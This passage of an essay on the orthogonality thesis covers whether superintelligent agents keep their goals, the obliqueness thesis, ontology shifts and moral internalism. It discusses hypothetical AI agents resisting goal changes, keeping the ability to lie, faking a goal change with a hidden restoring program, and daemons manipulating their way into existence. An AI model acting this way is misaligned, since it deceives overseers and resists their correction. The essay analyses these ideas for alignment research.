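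Demski and his co-authors sketch basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. They study several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* reports their proof that, under one version, the agent has no strict preference for modifying itself. It never expects a rewrite to be better than continuing as it is, though it might regard some rewrites as equally good.

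The result assumes the agent has coherent probabilities and is logically omniscient, meaning it knows every logical consequence of what it knows. No real agent meets these assumptions. An agent that already knows every consequence also has less to gain from becoming more intelligent, so the theorem leaves out much of what makes self-improvement risky. *Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to weaken the assumptions, partly by replacing an exact condition with one that allows a gap that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns.

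Less idealised agents need an enormous amount of computing. According to Arbital, the latest designs in early 2017 were for agents that could reason about themselves, kept their goals and were uncertain about mathematics they hadn't yet worked out. Their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If it were exactly 2^(2ⁿ) steps for a proposition of size *n*, a machine running a billion steps per second would need about four seconds for size 5 and about 585 years for size 6.

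All of these designs leave the utility function open, as the simpler formula for an ideal agent does, because the reasoning about successors doesn't depend on it. Arbital concludes that someone who thinks all AIs will come to value sapient life has to claim that these designs can become efficient at pursuing that goal but not at making paperclips.

That is a fair challenge, but the designs are weaker evidence than they may seem. Their creators began with agents that have a separate utility function and looked for ways to make it stable, so the function unsurprisingly remained a free choice. The results don't show that an efficient mind could keep its goal separate, but they do show that being able to reason about itself needn't, by itself, undermine an agent's arbitrary goal.

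### Goals that might be harder to keep

According to Arbital, Christiano gives significant probability, though not the largest share, to the idea that powerful agents with limited computing power can keep only some tractable goals. On this view, a large agent may need to keep retraining its own parts, and perhaps it can supervise that training adequately only if its goal is a direct function of its sensory data.

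If a system's goal is to receive a high number from a sensor, it can compare the results of each new part it trains with the sensor reading. If its goal is more paperclips in distant factories, it has to judge whether the new part is helping to make paperclips or only producing convincing reports. Small errors in that judgement could build up over many rounds of training.

If Christiano's suggestion is right, the strong form is false, because some goals would be harder to keep than others. The weak form could still be true if an agent with unusual safeguards, or one that never retrained its parts, could pursue paperclips intelligently. But his suggestion doesn't favour benevolence, because human welfare is also a fact about the outside world and is harder to measure than paperclips.

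### When changing a goal pays

Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change its terminal goals:

- Other agents can see its goals and will treat it better if it changes them.
- Other agents care about what its goals are, and it wants to satisfy or frustrate them.
- Its present goals concern its own goals, as when it wants to become an agent that is moved by compassion.
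- Part of its utility function costs more to store or process than it is worth.

An agent may have reason to delete part of its utility function to free the resources used to store it. Suppose one clause matters only in a situation that has a one-in-a-million chance of arising, and having the clause would then be worth 10,000,000 paperclips. Its expected value is 10 paperclips. If storing it uses resources that could make 100 paperclips, the agent should delete it.

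In all four situations the agent uses its present goals to decide on the change, so they fit the formula for scoring successors. They are counterexamples to the claim that intelligent agents never change their goals. The wish to become compassionate does rule out one combination of intelligence and goal, since a superintelligence that wanted only to become compassionate, and was able to, would not stay uncompassionate forever. Like the wish to be stupid, this is a narrow exception that arises because the goal is about the agent's own traits.

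### Changing a goal to bargain

Miller and colleagues develop Bostrom's first situation into an argument against the thesis. They give three conditions that cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function: the AI expects the change to be an improvement by its old function, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

In one of their examples, a person called Alice can be nice or mean to the AI. The AI promises to reward her if she is nice. Suppose these are the numbers of paperclips it can make:

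| Alice's choice | The AI's choice | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | Break the promise | 1,000,000 |
| Nice | Pay the reward | 800,000 |
| Mean | No reward to pay | 300,000 |

Once Alice has been nice, the AI does better by breaking its promise. She foresees this and is mean, so the AI makes only 300,000 paperclips.

Now suppose the AI visibly adds a rule to its utility function that subtracts 500,000 points for breaking a promise. Breaking the promise would then score 1,000,000 − 500,000 = 500,000, while keeping it would score 800,000. Alice can see that the AI will keep its promise, so she is nice and the AI makes 800,000 paperclips. The change gains the AI 500,000 paperclips, as measured by its original utility function.

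An AI could also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers would leave it alone. Similarly, when two agents have to split $100 or get nothing, one that visibly can't bear to receive less than $80 may get $80, but if both adopt that attitude, they get nothing.

These changes don't always make an AI more honest. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroy it if it knows the castle is weak, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell. Suppose the AI loses 1,000,000 paperclips if the castle is destroyed and 100,000 if the fields are raided. An AI known to be incapable of lying would announce that a strong castle was strong, so the attacker would infer from its silence that a castle was weak. The AI would lose the castle half the time,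 losing an average of 500,000 paperclips. If the AI were known to be capable of lying, the attacker couldn't rely on what it said and would always raid the fields. The AI would then lose only 100,000 paperclips, so it would do better to remain able to lie.

An AI would do best if it could convince others that it had changed its goal without really changing it. It might hide a program that restored its old goal later. Other agents would suspect this and demand evidence that was hard to fake. The AI's new self would also look for hidden programs, since it wouldn't want the old goal back. These precautions make a change of goal less rewarding.

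A series of sensible goal changes can also end badly by the standard of the original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave no paperclips and 300 thumbtacks. By the shared goal, war scores 100 and giving in scores 150, so both allies give in and adopt a goal that includes hating paperclips, even though one of them began as a paperclip maximiser.

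Miller and colleagues suggest that when the AI first changes its goal, it could also, as a safeguard, make itself strongly averse to any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But allies will trust the new goal less if the old one still limits it.

These examples show that an intelligent agent's goals can depend on its intelligence, since it needs intelligence to see which changes to its goals would benefit it. That counts against Miller and colleagues' own strong thesis but not against the weak form, because an AI with no rivals would have no reason to give up its goal in a bargain.

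If others can see what an agent wants, they may treat an agent that loves paperclips worse than one that makes them for pay, and the first agent may then make fewer. This threatens Yudkowsky's strong form less than it may seem to, because his claim is about the thinking an agent has to do, and the disadvantage comes from how others react to the agent. The paperclip maximiser in the Alice example planned perfectly well, and that planning led it to change its goal.

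### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons). Arguments for goal preservation rely on means-rationality, but they argue that an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

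A critic of the paper simplifies one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and stops painting the next morning. She is working towards her goal on the first day and no longer has it on the second, so on the paper's account she is not means-irrational at any time.

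The critic replies that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and could see that this required keeping the goal. The paper anticipates this reply. It says that an agent normally may not deprive itself of the means to its goal, but that the goal itself is a special case, because by the time the failure happens the agent no longer has the goal. The critic answers that means-irrationality consists in neglecting a necessary means, and that Marian neglects one while she still has the goal.

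Commenters in a LessWrong discussion of the paper put the dispute in terms of utility functions. Suppose two actions would each make 10 paperclips now, but one would also make the agent want cakes instead. An agent that counts only the paperclips made in the next step has no preference between them, but one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make would avoid the action that changes its goal, because it would stop making paperclips once it wanted cakes. One commenter added that planning just two steps ahead would usually give an agent a reason to keep its goal.

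An agent might instead score each future by whatever utility function it will have then, which would give it a reason to adopt a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues (2016) call such agents hedonistic, and their paper includes a theorem entitled "Hedonistic agents self-modify". They also conclude that agents resist changes to their goals if they evaluate the future by their current goals.

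Southan replied that the argument isn't about short-sighted or hedonistic agents and doesn't predict what any agent will do. Southan held that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational, but that abandoning it isn't irrational. Southan also accepted that there could be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to preserve its goals, for example if it cared about them the way humans care about theirs.

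The critic seems right about agents that score successors by their present utility function, since such an agent would give dropping its goal a low score. Southan and his co-authors may still be right that an agent could have a shallower kind of terminal goal, which gives it no reason to mind losing the goal. If so, not all rational agents are required to preserve their goals. But both forms of the thesis require only that some possible agents evaluate the future by their present goals, and the timing problem doesn't rule those agents out.

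### The self-reference objection

Armstrong's version of the thesis excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, a forum post, argues that this exception covers every powerful agent that acts on the physical world. Such an agent is part of the world, so a goal about the world is indirectly about the agent too.

The post divides the agent into a model of the world, a value function, and a search process that uses both to choose actions. The model also has an aim of sorts, to predict accurately. If the model were much more intelligent than the search process, it might feed the search process false information so that the resulting actions made the model's predictions come true. A much more intelligent search process might instead tamper with the model. The post concludes that a powerful agent's values must include a rule against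 breaking its world model, and that this contradicts the thesis.

Some commenters replied that an agent doesn't need such a rule, because it already has an instrumental reason to keep its model accurate. A paperclip maximiser that damaged its own forecasts would make fewer paperclips. Others objected that the post treats parts of one agent as rival agents. To deceive the search process usefully, the model would need its own accurate picture of the world and its own way of choosing actions, so it would be a second complete agent inside the first.

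Even if an agent needed a special rule, "make paperclips and don't break your world model" would be almost as arbitrary a goal as "make paperclips". The rule would complicate every agent equally, including one that worked for pay. The objection applies only to goals that require an agent to damage its own reasoning, which Bostrom and Armstrong already treat as exceptions.

### Could keeping a goal limit an agent's power?

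A commenter on the Arbital article pointed out that the Gandhi argument shows only that agents will try to keep their goals, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. An agent with circular preferences, for example, might protect them and so remain easy to exploit.

An agent with consistent preferences could also limit itself by refusing upgrades that it can't check. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can make 10,000,000 paperclips, and an upgrade would double that but has a 60% chance of destroying its goal. The expected output with the upgrade is 0.4 × 20,000,000 = 8,000,000 paperclips, which is less than it can make already, so it refuses. If every further upgrade were this risky, it would stop improving.

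An agent whose only goal was for the most intelligent possible machine to exist could accept the upgrade, because it wouldn't care what its successor wanted. It might become more powerful than the paperclip maximiser. But it wouldn't necessarily be better at making paperclips for pay, since a successor that no longer wanted the payment would stop working.

The weak form doesn't depend on self-improvement. Even if a cautious paperclip maximiser stopped improving itself at a certain level of intelligence, a more intelligent one might still be possible, provided someone could build it with that goal from the start.

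## Does becoming more intelligent change what an agent values?

An agent can protect its goal only if it has a definite one. The Gandhi argument assumes that it does, in the form of a utility function that stays the same while the agent's forecasts improve. Jessica Taylor argued in 2024 that real minds don't divide neatly into fixed goals and improving forecasts. This is the basis of Taylor's obliqueness thesis, that growing intelligence changes values without making all agents' values converge. Taylor's arguments for the thesis are informal and vary a good deal in strength.

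### Tidying up inconsistent values

Taylor argues that an agent's values should become more consistent as it becomes more intelligent. An ideal agent has coherent probabilities and preferences that fit a utility function, but working out what such an agent would do in a complex world takes far more computing than any real agent has. Real agents take shortcuts, so some of their preferences conflict. Because these conflicts leave them open to money pumps, agents have a reason to remove them once they are intelligent enough to notice them. On this view, it is awkward to combine low intelligence with perfectly consistent values, or high intelligence with very inconsistent ones.

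The agent that traded fruit in a circle shows how making preferences consistent could change agents' values without making them converge. It can break the circle by reversing any one of its three preferences. Bananas come top if it reverses its preference for apples over bananas, cherries if it reverses bananas over cherries, and apples if it reverses cherries over apples. Intelligence gives the agent a reason to adopt a consistent order, but not a reason to choose one of these three over the others.

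This is good evidence that intelligence and values are not statistically independent. It is weaker evidence against the strong form, because an ideal agent needs more computation to find the best action than to score the results. A chess program with little computing power plays badly, but its goal of winning is perfectly consistent. An unintelligent paperclip maximiser could likewise count paperclips correctly but be bad at finding ways to make them.

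Taylor could answer that a limited agent can rarely look far enough ahead to evaluate final outcomes. It relies on rough estimates of how promising a situation is, and those estimates mix what it wants with what it has learned. A chess program, for example, might value a queen at nine pawns and later revise the figure. But the program has a fixed standard for correcting its estimates, which is whether it wins, and it is less clear that people have such a standard.

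### Trading beliefs for values

Taylor's next argument is that beliefs and values can partly stand in for each other. An agent that maximises expected utility gives each action *a* this score:

Score(*a*) = Σ P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*)

Here *w* is a possible world, P(*w*) is its probability, and U(*a*, *w*) is the utility of what the action leads to in that world. Now choose a positive number *k*(*w*) for each world, multiply the world's probability by it, and divide the utility there by the same number:

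Σ [*k*(*w*) × P(*w*)] × [U(*a*, *w*) / *k*(*w*)] = Σ P(*w*) × U(*a*, *w*)

The *k*'s cancel, so every action keeps its score. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total divides every score by the same amount, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

Suppose agent A thinks steel is equally likely to be cheap or expensive next year. It can build a factory now or wait, and it scores each result by the number of paperclips made. Agent B has different beliefs and values, derived from A's using *k* = 4 for the world where steel is expensive and *k* = 1 for the world where it is cheap. Multiplying A's probabilities by *k* gives weights of 0.5 for cheap steel and 2 for expensive steel, which normalize to probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8.

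| Agent | Action | Utility if steel is cheap | Utility if steel is expensive | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.5 and 0.5) | Build | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| A (0.5 and 0.5) | Wait | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| B (0.2 and 0.8) | Build | 100 | 5 | 24 |
| B (0.2 and 0.8) | Wait | 40 | 15 | 20 |

Both agents build, and they would also respond in the same way to new evidence. Suppose they read a report that is three times as likely to appear if steel will be expensive. A's scores become 40 for building and 55 for waiting, and B's become about 12.3 and 16.9, so both now wait. Someone who saw only their choices could not tell which agent expected expensive steel and which cared more about what happened if steel was expensive.

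Taylor thinks the strong form is probably false of beliefs, since intelligence clearly affects what an agent believes. If beliefs and values are interchangeable, the strong form is probably false of values too. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the argument from consistency.

It is weak partly because B's utility has to depend on the state of the world as well as the outcome. B gives 20 paperclips a score of 20 if steel is cheap but only 5 if it is expensive, so B doesn't value every paperclip equally. An agent that does value them equally reveals its beliefs through its bets. Suppose an agent can choose either 10 paperclips if steel turns out cheap or 10 if it turns out expensive. A and B are both indifferent, since each offer is worth 5 to A and 2 to B. But an agent with B's beliefs that valued every paperclip equally would value the offers at 2 and 8, and would take the second.

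Someone could restore the trade-off by using a utility function over whole histories, which can treat the price of steel as part of the outcome. Even so, the result limits only what an observer can infer from an agent's choices. It gives no reason to expect the agent's goal to change as it learns. A and B learned the same thing from the report and differ only in their starting probabilities, or priors. An ideal agent's priors may be as arbitrary as its goal, so this kind of belief is a poor example of something that intelligence settles.

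Taylor anticipates roughly this objection, that an agent's values and one part of its beliefs could stay fixed while the rest improve, but doubts that a limited mind's beliefs divide that way.

Taylor also notes that Yudkowsky's paid-agent test relies on the same trade-off, since it replaces a strange desire for paperclips with a strange belief that aliens will pay for them. A more intelligent agent would revise its beliefs about which aliens were honest and what they would reward. That is a problem for the paid agent, but the willing agent has no beliefs about payment to revise, so it could still do at least as well.

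### Logical induction

Logical induction is an algorithm for reasoners that aren't logically omniscient. It gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, using a kind of betting market:

1. Programs bet on whether statements are true, and more programs join as time goes on.
2. The market prices serve as probabilities.
3. A theorem prover keeps working in the background and settles the bets on each statement that it proves or refutes.

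Suppose one of the statements is that the trillionth decimal digit of pi is 7. Its price should stay near 0.1 until the theorem prover works out the digit, and then move to 0 or 1. But some statements are undecidable, meaning that nobody can prove or refute them from the axioms. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms leaves some statements undecidable if it is rich enough for arithmetic and a program can list it. The price of an undecidable statement can settle at different levels in different markets, so two reasoners of this kind could disagree about it forever. Taylor takes this as evidence against the diagonality thesis.

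However, these prices don't stay fixed. Suppose the market prices an undecidable statement X at 0.3 and another, Y, at 0.7. The theorem prover then shows that X is true exactly when Y is. The two prices have to converge, perhaps at 0.5, though nobody will ever prove X or Y. We also can't easily know in advance which statements are undecidable. The algorithm therefore doesn't divide into one part that converges on the truth and another that never changes.

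Taylor applies this to values by imagining that the market's language includes symbols for utility, so that programs can bet on statements about how good various outcomes are. The prices of these statements would become more consistent and plausible over time. The agent's values would therefore change as it thought, but wouldn't necessarily end up the same as another agent's.

If an agent stored its values in the market that logical induction uses, they would probably drift. But a designer could keep the goal out of the market by writing a fixed rule that counts paperclips and using the market only to estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield. Logical induction is therefore an example of how a mind could reason well without a separate, fixed set of values, but it doesn't show that every mind must work that way. It also takes far too much computing to be practical.

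Taylor has two answers to the suggestion of a separate goal. First, the undecidable statements would still leave some of the agent's beliefs open, so two agents with the same rule might keep acting differently however intelligent they became. Second, Taylor expects simple divisions between beliefs and values to fail when a system does a lot of computation. A system that searches through an enormous number of programs may find one that is a better agent than the system itself and has different aims. Researchers call such programs *optimisation daemons*. In a logical inductor, for example, one of the betting programs might manipulate the prices to get itself built in the real world.

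Daemons resemble the self-spreading routines that worried Christiano. They would make any goal harder to keep, and Taylor gives no reason to think they would be worse for an agent that wants paperclips than for one that wants people to flourish. So although they cast doubt on whether simple designs would work at scale, they don't yet suggest that some goals are harder to keep than others.

Taylor's case would be weaker if someone designed an agent that had the benefits of logical induction but started with a fixed prior and updated in the standard way. A designer could then choose the prior in advance and would not have to change it later. Taylor reports that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor used to work, tried for some time to design such an agent and failed.

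### What people do when they reflect

Taylor also points out that people who have thought more about their values are more likely to accept conclusions that others find odd, such as that most people avoid risk far too much when they bet, or that being the same person doesn't depend on keeping the same atoms. They often reach these conclusions by noticing a symmetry. For example, physics provides no way to tell apart two carbon atoms of the same kind, so someone who wanted to keep their own atoms may stop caring about it. Taylor expects more intelligent agents to notice more symmetries and adjust their values to fit.

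Taylor finds it hard to see these adjustments as changes in belief rather than in values, but in some cases a change in belief seems the natural description. The person may have cared about survival all along and believed that it depended on keeping the same atoms. Hume's account of the fruit that turns out not to be delicious would then apply. The pattern may also partly reflect who chooses to spend time on such questions. A paperclip maximiser already counts two identical paperclips equally, so this symmetry would give it nothing to correct.

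Human brains don't seem to have one part for beliefs and another for values. People form values partly through language, which changes as they learn and argue. Taylor cites the philosopher Peter Singer as an example of moral reflection changing what people say and do. People may also switch from calling themselves basically selfish to basically altruistic, or the reverse, while behaving much as before. If Taylor is right, people may not have terminal goals of the kind the orthogonality thesis describes. People would then be poor evidence for the thesis, but other minds might still have such goals.

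### Goals in an outdated picture of the world

An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and categories it uses to describe the world. Taylor argues that more intelligent agents adopt more realistic ontologies. Since a utility function scores the things in an ontology, a change of ontology can disturb the goal.

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its description of the world may not mention them. The agent can't plan until it works out what its goal now means. A designer could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of sensory inputs, as with AIXI, since these stay the same when the agent's theories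 change. But de Blanc wants agents whose goals are about the world itself.

His proposal is to translate each state in the new ontology into states in the old one, and then apply the old utility function:

U(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U(old state)

Here φ is the probability the translation assigns to each old state. To choose φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, so that either model can be used in place of the other. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the effect of a move there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as from the new model. The two models should also predict the same observations for the agent. A program adjusts the translations to make the total error as small as it can.

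De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a four-cell corridor and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best translation from ten runs matches each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and splits the new middle cell almost evenly between two old cells. The last column below shows what the same translation would do if the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell instead.

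| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation works well for the right end, but for the second cell it creates a place half as good as the goal, though the old utility function had no such place. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large ontologies.

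Taylor doubts that there is a satisfactory method for translating an agent's goals from an old theory to a new one, but would drop this argument if someone found such a method. Ideally, a new theory would keep the structure of the old one and add detail. Changes in physics haven't been like that, so the translation has to distort something. An agent could choose the translation that distorts the least, but it would need a way to measure distortion, and Taylor thinks that choosing a measure is more a matter of preference than of rationality. De Blanc's measure of error is one such choice.

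### Paperclips and phlogiston

A commenter on Arbital asked whether a powerful agent could maximise phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed escaped from things as they burned, and, if it couldn't, why paperclips should be different. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think the answers were different, and pointed to his discussion of an agent that considers only classical theories of atoms.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes AIXI-atomic, a version of AIXI designed to make as much diamond as possible. Its utility function counts carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and it can represent only universes made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It therefore tries to make diamond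 in the supposed world outside the simulation, and it is not obvious what it would do in ours.

AIXI-atomic keeps its goal perfectly, but the goal no longer connects to our world as its designers intended. As Arbital points out, it behaves exactly like an agent that believes in quark-based universes but gives everything in them the same score. This is an extreme case of a difference in beliefs having the same effect on behavior as a difference in values.

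A phlogiston maximiser could be in a similar position. Suppose it understands modern chemistry and thinks there is a one in a billion chance that phlogiston exists. If phlogiston doesn't exist, all its actions score the same, so it would choose its actions for the case where phlogiston does exist. Becoming more intelligent needn't make it give up the goal, though its efforts would almost certainly fail. A person promised payment by aliens for phlogiston would do no better, so the case isn't a counterexample to the strong form.

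The concept of a paperclip is much easier to carry over to a new theory of physics. Suppose an agent first thinks of the world as made of solid objects and of a paperclip as a bent wire that can hold sheets of paper together. It then learns that the wire consists of iron atoms, and later that atoms are not fundamental either. Each new theory has to match the old one's predictions about everyday objects, so almost every ordinary paperclip has an obvious counterpart in the new description. Borderline cases are harder. The same commenter wondered whether the agent might loosen its definition of a paperclip after learning that static electricity can attract paper.

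These cases could matter enormously to a maximiser. If the smallest thing that counts as a paperclip weighs a gram, a tonne of iron will make a million of them. If a loop of wire weighing a millionth of a gram also counts, the same tonne will make a trillion. Under the second rule, the agent has no reason to make any other kind, but neither rule brings it closer to caring about people.

Arbital gives the example of a diamond maximiser that has never heard of neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so the agent would have to decide whether diamonds made from it counted. Arbital argues that this decision involves values, since no experiment could settle it.

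Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that if something an agent values turns out to consist of something else, the agent should by default value that instead. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth doesn't really exist and stop valuing it, or go on valuing it as particle motion. According to Arbital, both responses are consistent, so wanting to be coherent is no reason to prefer one over the other. Yudkowsky recommends the second as advice about what we should do, not as a prediction about what every mind will do.

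Yudkowsky therefore accepts much of what Taylor's argument from ontology needs. He agrees that learning can leave an agent's goal unclear and that there may be more than one consistent way to resolve it. He and Taylor disagree about whether someone will find a good general method for doing so.

Changing an agent's ontology does not always change its goals much. In a later online discussion, one commenter said that physics students don't usually change their tastes in art after learning quantum mechanics. Another replied that people who stop believing in an all-powerful, good God may change their goals a great deal. One explanation is that people keep everyday categories alongside physical ones, and quantum mechanics leaves most of the everyday ones usable. A realistic AI might do the same, thinking about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. Arbital describes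 this kind of layered model but says that nobody has yet worked out how to do probability theory with one.

These problems would count against the strong form if they were worse for an agent that wants paperclips than for one that makes them for pay. Both agents need to know what counts as a paperclip. For the paid agent, this is a factual question about what its employer will pay for. The agent that wants paperclips may have no one to ask, so it has to choose a rule. It can then pursue the revised goal as well as a paid agent could, but that goal may differ slightly from its original one. Goals about sensory inputs avoid this problem, unlike goals about the outside world. This fits Christiano's suggestion that goals about sensory inputs may be the only ones a powerful agent can keep.

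### Would intelligence make goals simpler?

Another argument is that an agent's goals might become simpler as it becomes more intelligent. More intelligent minds find shorter ways of representing things, as when a physicist replaces a table of measurements with an equation, and they may do the same with their goals. The simplest goals may be something like filling the universe with copies of a tiny pattern, so an AI's goals might converge towards that.

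A critic objected that a goal isn't a description of the world, so an agent that finds better descriptions should restate its goal, not shrink it. The argument's author replied that goals and descriptions are hard to separate. In people, wanting something often seems much like a deep-rooted belief that it would be good, and the author reported trying to simplify moral goals much as one simplifies beliefs.

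But shortening a description doesn't always change its content. "The even numbers from 2 to 1,000" is much shorter than a list of those 500 numbers and means the same thing. If the list left out 34, however, the short version would add it. An agent could safely compress its goal if the meaning stayed the same, but it would normally resist a compression that changed the goal. The argument therefore needs a pressure towards simplicity strong enough to override goal preservation, or one that acts on agents before they can protect their goals.

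Another critic pointed out that more intelligent minds also represent more things. A dog's goals seem more complex than those of a single-celled paramecium, and the mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't understand. As an agent becomes more intelligent, each of its goals might become more compact while the whole set becomes more complex.

The author accepted that highly intelligent agents with complex goals are possible, and argued only about which goals are likely. Even if the argument is right, it is not very reassuring, because human values are complex and compression would threaten them more than it would threaten a wish for paperclips.

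### Do cheap goals make other goals harder?

Taylor argues that some goals can reuse parts of the mind that has them, and counts this against the strong form. For example, if a mind works by building algebraic structures and comparing them with the world, a goal about those structures would take little extra code to specify.

In the earlier example of an agent that cares for people, this kind of overlap made the agent 40,000 bits shorter than Taylor's formula predicts. The paperclip agent still takes 1,006,000 bits, exactly as predicted, so the shorter description of the caring agent doesn't make the paperclip agent any longer. The example refutes the claim that all goals are equally natural, but not Yudkowsky's strong form, which is only the claim that a goal brings no extra difficulty of its own.

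The paid-agent test gives the same result. Suppose the agent that cares for people, which takes 1,011,000 bits, makes paperclips because someone pays it in medicines. It also needs the 5,000-bit description of a paperclip to know what to make, so it takes at least 1,016,000 bits, which is 10,000 more than the agent that simply wants paperclips.

Reuse could still threaten the strong form in two ways. A goal might improve the machinery it shares, as a taste for novelty helped the simulated birds. Or a goal that fits the mind's concepts might be easier to keep when those concepts change. Either would be an advantage, but Taylor would need evidence beyond shorter code that it exists and that it doesn't disappear in better-designed agents.

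### Wei Dai's reply

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, questioned how much obliqueness changes in practice. Dai argued that if mature superintelligences can end up with different values, and only some of those values match ours or what ours should be, then AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the right values, "seems as important as ever". Dai thought this put Taylor closer in practice to Yudkowsky than to Land, whose view implies that alignment doesn't matter.

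Dai also noted that Yudkowsky had recognised similar complications early on. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, was that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which already allows for values that change with reflection. Taylor answered that the proposal seems to assume it is easy to carry human values into a new ontology. In Taylor's view, we have less influence over the future than Dai supposes, and we can influence only a translation of our values, which differs from the original. Taylor added that aligning a superintelligence with existing human values is probably impossible.

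The arguments don't establish that much. Dai replied that there might be a general method for translating goals from any ontology to any other, and that the failure to find one so far is very weak evidence that none exists. Dai therefore wanted to keep humanity's options open, for example by pausing AI development. Taylor thought this gave too much weight to unlikely scenarios in which people today have enormous influence over the far future, and preferred to start by forecasting what would happen without intervention.

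They also differ over how much values can vary. Taylor guesses that the relation between intelligence and values is only about three degrees from diagonal, while admitting that it isn't clear what question this answers. Nobody has proposed a way to measure the angle. A small angle from diagonal would mean that highly intelligent agents tended to have similar values, but those values could still be very different from ours.

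## Would an agent that knew moral truths have to act on them?

If there are facts about what is right, and learning them changes what an agent wants, then highly intelligent agents might end up with the same values after all. A paperclip maximiser would study ethics, find out that paperclips don't matter, and stop. This is more or less what Yudkowsky believed as a young man. As an argument it has four premises:

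1. There are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Philosophers call this view *moral realism*.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Knowing them would give it a motive to act on them.
4. That motive would be stronger than any motive it had to do something else.

The argument that a superintelligence would discover moral truths and act on them fails if any one of its premises is false. It fails if there are no moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence could miss them and go on making paperclips. It could also know them and not care, as a historian can know the rules of a dead religion without wanting to follow them. Or it could care, but too little to override its other goals. Suppose a paperclip maximiser learns that destroying villages is wrong, and this gives it a motive worth 1,000 paperclips to leave a particular village alone. It would spare the village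 if the ore underneath could make only 600 paperclips, but would destroy it for enough ore to make 5,000,000.

The argument is also less secure than it may feel, because it needs four premises. If someone gives moral realism an 80% chance, and each later premise an 80% chance assuming the earlier ones are true, they should give all four together about a 41% chance.

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a forum post, argues that more intelligent agents tend to have truer beliefs, including truer moral beliefs, and that believing something is wrong is a good motive for not doing it. Because these are tendencies, the post concludes only that superintelligent agents are likely to be moral. It concedes that this doesn't refute the weak form, since there could be an exception among all possible minds. The argument is a stronger objection to the strong form. If intelligent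 minds pick up moral motives by default, an agent that went on wanting paperclips for their own sake, rather than to raise money for hospitals, for example, would need something to keep those motives out.

### Which kind of internalism conflicts with the thesis?

Philosophers use "moral internalism" for several views about how morality and motivation are connected. The usual ones concern moral judgements. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) defines internalism as the view that there is a necessary link between sincerely judging, for example, that stealing is wrong and having "at least a minimal motivation" not to steal. Externalists think someone can sincerely make that judgement and feel no motivation at all. According to Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), many internalists hold a weaker view, on which the judgement motivates only people who are, for instance, psychologically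 normal or practically rational, or on which other motives can defeat this motivation.

Universalist moral internalism is the view that moral facts must motivate any mind that knows them. Arbital coined the name because most philosophers mean something else by internalism. The usual view is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, and it doesn't require every intelligent mind to make one.

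| View | What it claims | Could a superintelligence want only paperclips? |
|---|---|---|
| Externalism | Someone can sincerely judge an act wrong and have no motive to avoid it | Yes |
| Conditional internalism | The judgement motivates anyone who meets some condition, such as being practically rational | Yes, if the machine doesn't meet the condition |
| Strong judgement internalism | Every sincere moral judgement brings some motive | Yes, if the machine makes no sincere moral judgements |
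| Universalist internalism | Moral facts motivate any mind that knows them | Only if the machine can fail to know the facts |

If an internalist view allows other motives to outweigh the moral one, a machine could have the moral motive and still go on making paperclips. So even universalist internalism conflicts with the thesis only if we also assume that a superintelligence would know the moral facts and that the moral motive would prevail.

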